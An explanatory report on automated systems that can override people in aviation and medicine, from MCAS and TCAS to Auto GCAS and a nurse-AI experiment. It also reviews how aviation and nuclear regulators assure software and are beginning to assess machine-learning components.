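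The assumption that pilots would respond quickly determined how much evidence Boeing needed. It led Boeing to class a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which may occur with a probability of up to 1 in 100,000. The limit for a "hazardous" failure is 1 in 10 million, and designers usually need two sensors to meet it. The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, enough for two uncorrected activations to reach the nose-down limit of 4.2 degrees, but it did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment.

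The angle-of-attack sensor had a good record. Over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 false stall warnings, or about one every 10 million hours, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. On earlier models, such a failure shook the control column and confused some of the displays. On the MAX, it also moved the stabiliser. The old record was therefore good evidence of how often the sensor failed, but not of what a failure would now do. The MAX's early service was also unlikely to show this, because at the old rate, the chance of any such failure in the fleet's first 500,000 hours or so was only about 5 per cent.

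The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) lists seven safety issues that Boeing had to resolve before the 737 MAX could return to service. Four concern what the aircraft's automatic flight-control software, MCAS, could do and what the pilots could see.

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One sensor | Both sensors |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after each use of the trim switches, while the reading stayed high | Once per high-angle event |
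| Strength | A fixed movement, wherever the stabiliser already was | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column |
| Warning that the sensors disagree | Only if the airline had chosen an optional display | On every aircraft |

When two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong, so the cautious response is to leave MCAS off. The redesign therefore accepts that MCAS will more often fail to activate when needed, in return for fewer false activations. This is presumably tolerable because the aircraft seldom needs MCAS, whereas a false activation can be fatal.

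The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. While reviewing the whole system against that standard, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely remote failure in the flight control computers that had also required a timely response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor to detect and shut down erroneous stabiliser commands.

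MCAS shows most clearly that a simple or certified system is not necessarily trustworthy. Its software could probably have been proved to meet its specification, since it seems to have done what its designers intended. Because the system was simple, its weakness was easy to describe: one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. But someone still had to work out how the pilots would react and whether the stabiliser could reach its limit, and the certification process did not do this adequately.

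### The Airbus A330 near Learmonth

Ten years earlier, on 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with three independent sources of angle-of-attack data had also dived without a command from its pilots. The A330's flight control computers have full authority over its controls and can lower the nose if the angle of attack seems too high. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending intermittent false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down.

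The command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, and twelve people were seriously hurt. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) gives this account.

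The fault was in a small filter. While all three units agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those two departed significantly from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked for a single spike but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, apparently because a later spike could arrive just as the remembered value expired. The filter failed to use the correct readings that the two healthy units gave throughout the flight.

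The filter was very reliable by the usual measure. This was the only time the flaw had changed an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB concluded that its frequency was acceptable for a hazardous failure. The average rate is below the threshold of 1 in 10 million hours, but with one failure in 28 million hours, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 1 in 6 million, so the service record alone would not have established compliance.

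The figure is much less impressive when limited to flights on which the filter encountered this fault. The ATSB knew of three occasions when a unit of this model produced such spikes, and one ended in a dive. Nearly all of the 28 million hours were the kind of easy cases that Rudin warns can inflate measured performance.

The investigators never established what caused the spikes, though they considered possibilities including a software bug, electromagnetic interference and a high-energy particle from the atmosphere. Airbus could remove the danger without knowing the cause. According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the company first gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned the filter so that incorrect data from any one of the three units could not affect it. This fix is stronger than blocking spikes at one particular interval, because it doesn't depend on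 knowing how a unit will fail.

A verification program can also check this kind of property. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations missed the flaw when Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992. A search for any sequence of readings from one faulty unit that produces a dive might well have found the 1.2-second pattern, if someone had thought to specify the property.

### The collision over Überlingen

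TCAS II, the hand-coded predecessor of ACAS X, instructs pilots to climb or descend. These instructions are called resolution advisories. The system cannot move the aircraft itself, so whether it can overrule an air traffic controller depends on what the pilots believe the rules are.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the sequence of events.

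| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller instructs the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb; the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent; the crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller does not take it in |
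| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

TCAS was using better information than the controller had at that moment. The systems on the two aircraft exchanged data directly and advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller was working alone at two workstations, and technicians had put his radar into a reduced mode without the visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision. His telephone lines were down, so a colleague in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. He did not know that TCAS had advised the Boeing to descend, and his radar screen could not have shown the descent until 20 seconds before the collision.

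TCAS could in principle have reversed its advice once the Tupolev descended, but its logic allowed a reversal only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft had started about 50 feet apart and descended together, so they never met that condition. The designers had restricted reversals because pilots would lose trust in TCAS if it changed its advice too often.

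The rules could be read as allowing both crews' decisions. The BFU found that one annex of the international rules clearly described the danger of manoeuvring against an advisory, but it was mainly technical and pilots had little reason to consult it. Another document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) allowed pilots to use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions and visual observation as the most important protection against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. DW reported that even after the accident, European officials insisted that pilots had to follow TCAS, while Russian officials expected them to weigh both TCAS and the controller's instructions before deciding.

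There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board came within 35 feet of each other after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

Three months after the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may decline to follow an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO later changed its rules along these lines.

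This rule gives the machine priority over a person, and its value comes only partly from TCAS being right more often. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent might have separated the aircraft, and so might a climb by the Tupolev while the Boeing descended. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. Crews who cannot consult each other need to know in advance which instruction the other will obey, so a clear priority can prevent a collision even if neither source is always better. The same reasoning applies wherever a new predictor and an old rule can both issue instructions, and it favours deciding which takes precedence before anyone has to act.

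### The F-16's ground-collision system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from the pilot and pulls up when the predicted recovery path comes too close to the ground. Pilots can override it, according to Defence Blog, but it acts without their input, so it also protects a pilot who is distracted or unconscious.

Its designers ranked three aims in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because fighter pilots fly steeply towards the ground on purpose, and one who expects the system to interfere has a reason to switch it off. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, NASA's project manager Mark Skoog recalls that fighter pilots once resisted the technology.

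The designers avoided most nuisance activations by making the system wait until a crash is imminent but recovery is still possible. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. A 5 g pull-up would follow a curve with a radius of about 1,000 metres and lose about 135 metres of height. A system that took over at 300 metres would interrupt a pilot who intended to pull out at 250. A system that waited until just above 135 metres would interrupt almost nobody who was about to recover alone.

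Waiting also gives the system better evidence of whether the pilot is alert, because an alert pilot would have pulled up before the last moment. Two seconds earlier, an unconscious pilot's dive may look exactly like an attack run. However, waiting leaves a smaller margin for error. This aircraft loses 100 metres of height every second, and any mistake in the terrain data further reduces the few metres that remain.

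Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) evaluated 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If we treat the pull-ups as independent tests that represent real dives, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of failure is about 1 in 560. That limit would be far too high for a reactor trip at a plant with no other protection, but it is ample here because nearly all pilots in such dives would otherwise die. The flights provide much weaker evidence about needless activations. Even if none occurred in the 103 flights, the upper limit would be about 3 per cent per flight, which may be another reason for putting "do no harm" first.

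AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The page is undated, so the total may have risen since, and an earlier AFRL count was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one rescued pilot, who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre in May 2016 and met the engineers and test pilots who had tested the system that August. Fighter Sweep describes a save in which the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, with less than 30 seconds between the loss of control and full recovery.

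AFRL also says that flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. That is the developer's own estimate, but the rescues make it hard to argue that machines should never override people. The unconscious pilot would have died if the system had needed his consent to take control. Its success led to wider use, including on the F-35 from 2019.

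MCAS and Auto GCAS both move an aircraft's nose without a command from the pilot. A single wrong sensor reading was enough to make MCAS start a dive, and it kept pushing the nose down again. Auto GCAS acts when a crash is otherwise almost certain, moves the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. A false activation of Auto GCAS would usually take control for a few seconds and make the aircraft climb, which could still be dangerous near other aircraft.

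### Nurses and a wrong prediction

A common alternative to giving a predictor a veto is to let it advise while a person decides. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test of this arrangement by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and the algorithm could not override any of them.

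Each participant reviewed ten patients remotely and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the algorithm's predicted percentage chance of an emergency, its annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither.

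Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 per cent, but when the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent. A fall that large is possible only if scores can go below zero. For example, if the score was concern for emergency patients minus concern for other patients, a negative score would mean that participants worried more about the patients who were not emergencies.

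The annotations made very little difference, even though some of them did not support the prediction beside them. Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect they had. An explanation can therefore give users enough information to detect an error without getting them to act on it.

The algorithm might still look like a success on average. If a right prediction raises performance by 55 per cent and a badly wrong one lowers it by 100 per cent, both measured from the same baseline, average performance improves as long as fewer than about 35 per cent of predictions are badly wrong. A hospital that looked only at the average could introduce the algorithm with confidence. But it would harm the patients it was wrong about, and nurses would be least able to help those patients.

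A safety case that counts a person as an independent check can underestimate the risk if that person tends to accept the model's errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and a nurse working alone misjudges 10 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases. But if the nurse accepts 80 per cent of the model's wrong predictions, both are wrong in 4 per cent of cases, eight times as many. Because her judgement now depends partly on the model's, the two share a common cause of failure, as two redundant channels can.

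Nearly all the participants in the experiment were students, and no patient was at risk. The effect might have been smaller if the display had made the prediction less dominant, or if the participants had been experienced staff who had seen the same algorithm fail. Even so, the result seems strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that users will catch a predictor's errors. Morey and his colleagues recommend testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor predictions. A hospital could also ask nurses to record their own assessment before they see the prediction, though this experiment did not test that.

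Boeing had made a similar claim about pilots in its 737 MAX safety assessment, which relied on crews to overrule MCAS. Two Lion Air crews faced the same fault on consecutive days, and the first landed safely while the second crashed. Formal authority to overrule a machine does little good if the person who holds it does not know that the machine is acting, receives several conflicting alarms at once, or has only a few seconds to decide.

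### Missing counts and missing learned systems

We cannot estimate from these cases how often overrides help or harm. Investigators studied Learmonth and Überlingen because people were hurt, but they don't write long reports on flights in which a filter removes a data spike and nothing goes wrong. The ATSB's figure of 28 million flight hours is unusual because it provides a baseline for judging how often a failure occurred. Comparing the 346 deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes with the 12 pilots saved by Auto GCAS does not show that overrides do more harm than good, because the two systems had different jobs and their aircraft carried very different numbers of people.

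Prevented accidents are harder to count than accidents that happened. A rescue is about as clear as it can be when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but a pilot who was awake might have pulled up a moment later on his own. Nobody can say with much confidence how many stalls MCAS prevented, or how many TCAS advisories separated aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. To estimate Auto GCAS's net benefit, we would also need to know the fleet's flying hours, the number of needless pull-ups and any harm they did.

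Few of these systems used machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules for MCAS, the A330's filter, TCAS and Auto GCAS. The nursing experiment used an AI algorithm's predictions, but it measured how people reacted to them rather than how often such algorithms fail in hospitals. The cases are much better evidence about sensors, authority and human reactions than about errors specific to trained models. A learned controller connected to Lion Air's miscalibrated sensor would have received the same false angle. It might have detected the conflict with the aircraft's other instruments, or it might have put the aircraft into a dive for a reason that investigators could not trace to a specific value, such as the 1.2 seconds in the A330's filter.

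## How aviation and nuclear regulators assure software, and what they ask of AI

Almost all the systems in those accidents and rescues ran on rules engineers had written by hand. Aviation and nuclear regulators have decades of experience with such software and detailed methods for deciding whether it is safe enough to use. Their documents on machine learning are newer, and most are still drafts, proposals or research. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reports that commercial aircraft contained no AI components at the time, even in their entertainment systems.

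In both industries, the law sets safety requirements, and standards and guidance describe ways to meet them. US and European rules for airliners require that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable and that no single failure cause one. To show that they meet these rules, manufacturers normally follow three industry standards that regulators accept: ARP4761 for safety assessment, ARP4754 for system development and DO-178C for software. A manufacturer can propose another method, but must persuade the regulator that it is good enough.

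### From a hazard to an assurance level

Luettig and colleagues apply this process to their experimental system, ADIMA, which identifies the devices connected to an aircraft's computer. It measures each device's voltage-current curve, which differs between LEDs of different colours. One neural network checks whether the curve is familiar, and a second identifies the device. The computer then gives the device a task, such as lighting the cabin or providing emergency lighting.

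Under ARP4761, engineers first list the ways each function can fail and rate the effects.

| Failure | Effect | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong LED colour | Inconvenience | No safety effect |
| Reports a working LED as broken | Early maintenance | Minor |
| Reports a broken LED as working | A light stays dark without warning | Major |
| Detects no devices in the emergency lighting | No emergency lights | Hazardous |
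| Mistakes another device for an LED and sends it power | Possible fire | Catastrophic |

Unlike an accuracy score, the severity ratings distinguish a failure that produces the wrong colour from one that could cause a fire. Each rating sets the highest acceptable probability of the failure and a design assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software.

| Rating | Highest probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Code the tests must exercise |
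|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No requirement |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | No requirement |

ADIMA is at level A when it controls emergency lighting and at level D when it controls cabin lighting. Either version could presumably send power to the wrong device, so the cabin version can stay at level D only if something else, such as a limit on the current, prevents that from causing a fire.

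A system that could fail catastrophically does not always need level A throughout. If the catastrophic failure can happen only when two independent parts both fail, ARP4754 lets designers develop both parts to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C. Designers can therefore develop a machine-learning component to a lower level if a level A monitor guards against its failures. This arrangement does not help if one fault can defeat both parts, so Luettig and colleagues require ADIMA's emergency version to have redundant parts of different designs.

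### What DO-178C requires of the code

Under DO-178C, engineers refine the software requirements until they are detailed enough to program from. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. If the tests do not run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require a check by someone other than the developer.

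The coverage rule for level A has the name "modified condition/decision coverage". Suppose emergency lights should come on when the system is armed and either the main power has failed or the crew has pressed a switch. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Power failed | Switch pressed | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | On |
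| 2 | No | Yes | No | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Off |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | On |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the system is armed, and their results differ, so that condition independently affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the power failure, and tests 3 and 4 show it for the switch. If a programmer had left the switch out of the code, test 4 would fail.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

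Engineers can easily trace and test a neural network's program, because it consists of a few simple arithmetic steps and they can write a requirement for each. But almost all of the network's behaviour depends on its weights. An engineer can trace a weight of 0.37 to the training data and method, but usually not to a requirement such as "never treat a motor as an LED", because that behaviour depends on thousands of weights together.

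DO-178C allows engineers to keep numbers in a data file and verify them separately from the code. This works for the ACAS Xu table because a program can recompute the correct value of each of its 600 million entries. A single weight in a neural network has no correct value of its own, since two networks can have completely different weights and give nearly the same advice.

Code coverage also measures very little of the network's behavior. The only decision in an ACAS Xu network's code may be whether a unit's sum is negative. One input will normally make some of the 300 units' sums positive and others negative, so a single test can exercise both outcomes and reach full coverage. That test exercises only one of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of units being on or off. Coverage is useful for hand-written code because each branch usually has a purpose that someone can name.

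Luettig and colleagues conclude that current standards do not apply directly to machine learning, partly because data rather than written requirements specify what the model should do. The standards are easier to apply to some networks than to others. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proof. Engineers could therefore use a proof that an ACAS Xu network agrees with its table, since the table specifies the right answer exactly. No such table exists for recognising a runway in a camera image.

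### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its proposed substitute "learning assurance". Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down, code at the bottom and tests on the way up. EASA extends this into a W to make room for two rounds of checking:

1. Engineers define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model must work, and write requirements for the model and its data.
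2. They collect data and check that it is correct and covers those conditions.
3. They train the model and test it on separate data.
4. They convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer and test it again, since conversion can change its outputs.
5. They check the finished component against the original requirements and confirm that the data and training met theirs.

This replaces the missing trace from weights to requirements with a trace from data to conditions of use. The quality of the argument then depends on how well engineers can describe those conditions. This is easy for ADIMA, whose input is a curve of voltage against current. But if engineers describe the conditions for a runway camera with eight factors, such as rain and sun angle, and divide each into five levels, there are 390,625 combinations. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent in each, they would need about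 117 million images without a failure. They can test far fewer if they assume that similar conditions give similar results, but learning assurance then depends on that assumption. Learning assurance also cannot cover a factor that nobody listed.

Luettig and colleagues report that EASA's second concept paper sets high-level objectives but lacks detailed guidance on meeting them. When they applied it to ADIMA, they met key objectives, but many others did not apply because EASA had written them for systems that work with people. The concept paper covers the first two of EASA's three levels of AI, in which the AI assists people or works alongside them. A system with a safety veto acts alone, so it would probably belong to the third level.

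The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

### The joint standard, the FAA and runtime assurance

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint AI committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) analyzes why aviation's existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. The committee's main project is a process standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It would treat the model, the ordinary software around it and the hardware as a single "machine learning constituent". At first, it would cover only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) in less critical functions.

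The standard is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a draft for comment in August 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

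The same page's description of AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" is misleading for the models this standard will cover first. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can repeat its tests exactly. However, they cannot predict its output for a new input without running it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has chosen to gain experience with individual applicants before it writes detailed guidance. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan and sets no requirements. It separates "learned" AI, which stops learning before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Learned AI is much easier to assure because its test results stay valid.

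With NASA and the FAA, a working group has also developed three "Overarching Properties" that an applicant can argue for by whatever method suits the system. Luettig and colleagues give them as follows:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the implementation matches the defined behaviour in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: nothing extra in the implementation has an unacceptable effect.

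The 737 MAX's MCAS software seems to have had the second property but not the first. The third is particularly hard for a neural network, because nobody can identify the extra parts and remove them. When Luettig and colleagues used this method on ADIMA, they found several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt an argument. Finding defeaters seems more useful than completing a checklist, though an applicant has to look for them honestly.

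ASTM F3269 addresses the problem at the level of the whole system, through runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised it in 2021 to cover aircraft more generally. Unlike ED-324, it is a published standard, but a regulator still decides whether to accept it for a particular aircraft. Runtime assurance also fits ARP4754, because most of the assurance burden falls on the runtime monitor, which engineers can develop under DO-178C.

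According to the engineering-automation proposal *GURU*, the FAA itself introduced an AI system for managing airspace in September 2026, but human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### Nuclear protection in layers

Nuclear regulators rely more heavily on the plant's architecture. Under defence in depth, designers build in several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. The layers are meant, in order, to prevent faults, detect and control them, shut down and cool the reactor, and limit any release of radioactive material. The fuel cladding, the reactor vessel and the containment building are successive barriers to that release.

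US law also requires protection systems to work despite any single failure. This is why many plants have four channels and require signals from two to trigger a shutdown. If technicians have taken one channel out of service and another fails, the remaining two can still shut down the reactor.

Protection systems must also be separate from control systems. Suppose both use the same water-level sensor, and it reads too high. The control system would reduce the flow of water, and the protection channel connected to that sensor would not detect that the real level was falling. The US General Design Criteria, which are binding for conventional water-cooled plants, allow the two systems to share some parts, but if a shared part fails, the rest of the protection system must still meet every requirement.

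Redundancy works well against random hardware faults. If each of four channels fails independently on 1 demand in 1,000, at least three fail together on about 4 demands in a billion. Four copies of the same neural network do not give this benefit. If the network misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and all four copies receive nearly the same readings, they will miss the same hazards, and the system will fail on about 1 demand in 1,000, which is 250,000 times as often.

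The same problem affects ordinary software. *GURU* cites a 2026 review by Liu and Ma, which found that software faults shared by every identical copy are the dominant common-cause concern in digital plant systems. The usual defence is diversity, which means adding a second system with a different design. After the breaker failures at Salem, the NRC adopted a rule requiring equipment that can start emergency cooling even if the normal trip system fails. In pressurised-water reactors, this equipment must be diverse from the trip system. Since 1993, NRC policy has also called for applicants to assess common-cause failures in digital systems. The NRC broadened the policy in 2023, and applicants can now sometimes use a risk analysis to justify an alternative to a diverse backup.

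These principles make it very difficult to give a learned model the power to cancel a trip. One model that could block all four channels would break the single-failure requirement. Running a copy in each channel would meet the requirement for hardware faults, but all four copies would share any fault in the network itself. Four different networks trained on the same simulator would all inherit the simulator's errors. A model that can only add a trip faces far fewer obstacles, though it must not interfere with the other channels.

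### Regulators' studies of AI in nuclear plants

The NRC has studied AI but has not adopted binding rules specific to it. According to *GURU*, the agency's 2024 gap assessment lists four problems with learned models: distribution shift, opacity, rare inputs and the lack of a reliable way to judge whether an output is right. The assessment can influence future guidance, but neither it nor the NRC's expectation that safety-significant roles use physics-based models binds plant owners.

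*GURU*, a paper from the company that built the system of the same name, states in its abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires" the system's design, in which learned models make proposals and validated physics decides. The body of the paper acknowledges, however, that its sources include a proposed rule, concept papers, an unfinished standard and research, and that they are "not one certification regime". The sources do seem to agree on an independent check and a human with the authority to override, but that agreement is much looser than "requires" suggests.

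Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and expects each operator to show in a safety case how its plant meets them. For important software, inspectors look for evidence of "production excellence", meaning that the developers followed high standards throughout, and for independent confidence-building, such as analysis by a separate team and statistical tests of the finished product. Developers could provide independent evidence for a learned model if the claim they make for it is modest enough to test. Production excellence is harder to show while the industry has little agreed practice for training such models.

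ONR and Britain's Environment Agency ran a joint trial with people from the industry to examine possible uses of AI. In 2024, ONR also published a set of considerations for AI with the US and Canadian regulators. They advise judging an application by the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy. A learned model that sorts maintenance records would therefore need much less evidence than one that moves control rods. The trial and the considerations don't change the law, and operators still have to make the same safety case.

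### Autonomous operation under the proposed Part 57

The most permissive of these documents is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed US rule for very small reactors that would create a new Part 57 of the federal nuclear regulations. Applicants would have to describe any design features for remote or autonomous operation. According to the agency's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, they could include features and programs that enable off-site or autonomous operation. Autonomous operation might involve machine learning, but it can also rely on conventional automation.

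The rule would control the risk mainly by restricting which reactors qualify. An applicant would have to show that a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) in an accident, even if no protective action were taken and one safety-related component failed. The reactor could contain at most 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium, compared with 71 to 154 tonnes in the large water-cooled reactors the NRC examined. Its power would also have to fall naturally as its temperature rose, and it would need highly reliable passive cooling.

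A learned controller could therefore run such a reactor while the safety case placed, in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, little or no reliance on the AI. The accident analysis would still have to include the worst commands the controller could give, such as removing the control rods as fast as the machinery allows. If the dose stayed below the limit even then, the owner could replace the controller without weakening that part of the case.

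Applicants could calculate the accident dose in two ways. A "maximum hypothetical accident" assumes a severe release, however unlikely, which simplifies the analysis. A "maximum credible accident" excludes unrealistic assumptions but needs more evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries, because the owner who used the simpler method would need more land around the reactor. As with the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K, an owner can either pay for more evidence or accept the costs of a more pessimistic analysis.

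Part 57 would not make the General Design Criteria mandatory, though applicants could use them as guidance. It also would not impose the usual nuclear quality-assurance requirements, so applicants could propose other programs. The case for these substantial relaxations depends almost entirely on the limited consequences of an accident, and it would be hard to make for a full-sized plant.

Even at reactors whose safety does not depend on operators, the NRC's proposal would let trained staff depart from the licence conditions in an emergency to protect the public, because the agency "cannot predict every possible scenario" a plant might encounter. This is a good argument for an override of last resort, since a designer cannot test for a situation nobody has thought of. But as the Lion Air crash showed, staff must also be able to tell when to use it.

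Part 57 was still a proposal in October 2026, and a presidential order had set a deadline of 23 November for the final rule. Also in October, the NRC called a different rule the first major change to its reactor regulations since the order (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule*). The provisions on remote and autonomous operation could change because the agency had asked for comments on them (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*). The NRC has also proposed a separate 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which may change other requirements (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

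### The two industries compared

| | Aviation | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Target failure rate | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure | Typically 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ per demand for a protection system |
| Safe state | None until the aircraft has landed | Shut down and cooled |
| Main source of confidence | Rigorous development, verification against requirements and service experience | Independent layers, large margins and diverse equipment |
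| Complex software | Acceptable at any level if it meets the objectives | Acceptable with a modest reliability claim, usually alongside a diverse system |
| Role now open to learned components | In principle, advice and less critical functions; more behind an assured monitor | Analysis, monitoring and advice; autonomous control of some small reactors if Part 57 becomes final |

The target rates can be close in practice, though they look very different. A reactor protection system that fails on 1 demand in 100,000 and faces two demands a year fails on average once in 50,000 years, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, which is near the aviation target. Reactor engineers reach this rate with a much weaker claim about each system, because demands are rare and a second system can also act. Flight-control software runs throughout every flight, so a fault can cause harm at any time.

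This difference affects how far the rest of the system could compensate for a learned component's failure. A reactor designer can rely on the shutdown system if a model fails, but an aircraft designer has to provide a fallback that can keep the aircraft flying, which may be nearly as hard to assure as the component it replaces.

### Whether process rules show safety

Critics argue that standards such as DO-178C measure effort. A developer who moves from level B to level A must meet two more objectives, check more of them independently and test the code more thoroughly. The acceptable probability of failure is 100 times lower at level A, but nobody has shown that the extra work makes software fail 100 times less often.

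Defenders reply that the level is meant to direct more effort to the software that could do the most harm, not to measure its failure rate. Engineers calculate probabilities mainly for hardware. Defenders can also cite Bloomfield and Rushby, who say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification.

The reply is strong for conventional software but doesn't apply to learning assurance. The record comes from code with written requirements, which most learned models lack. Luettig and colleagues observe that there is not yet enough practical experience with AI to establish best practices. A developer could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still have a model with an unknown rate of dangerous errors. Until learned models have a comparable record, process evidence for them should count for less than proof, relevant tests or an independent guard.

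Requiring an argument about the product, as in the Overarching Properties approach and British safety cases, addresses part of the criticism. But writing such an argument can also become a formality. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and the official inquiry found that its safety case was badly flawed and missed the danger. Whatever form the argument takes, someone independent has to look for flaws in it.

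### Whether caution costs too much

Other critics worry more about delay. By 2026 the joint aviation committee had worked for seven years without publishing its process standard. In a literature review by Luettig and colleagues, 34 per cent of proposed aerospace uses of AI were for predictive maintenance, and only three of the applications identified had a criticality as high as "hazardous". Years of waiting are difficult to justify on safety grounds where an AI system's failure would cause only an unnecessary inspection.

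In the nuclear industry, the argument is about licensing in general. POWER Magazine reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh treats regulatory uncertainty as a financial risk for developers and says America urgently needs more power. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* presents the NRC's proposed rule as a test of whether the agency can match the regulatory burden to the actual risk. The NRC estimates that the rule would save the agency and industry between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate for future savings.

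Opponents fear that speed will weaken independent review. At a hearing in May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency had lost its most experienced staff, and senators raised the possibility of "skipped steps", according to FedScoop. The Union of Concerned Scientists was among the sceptics of the rule the NRC finalised in October, which lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that safety standards had not changed. Keeping that commitment requires enough qualified reviewers. Staffing matters more for learned components, because few reviewers have experience with them.

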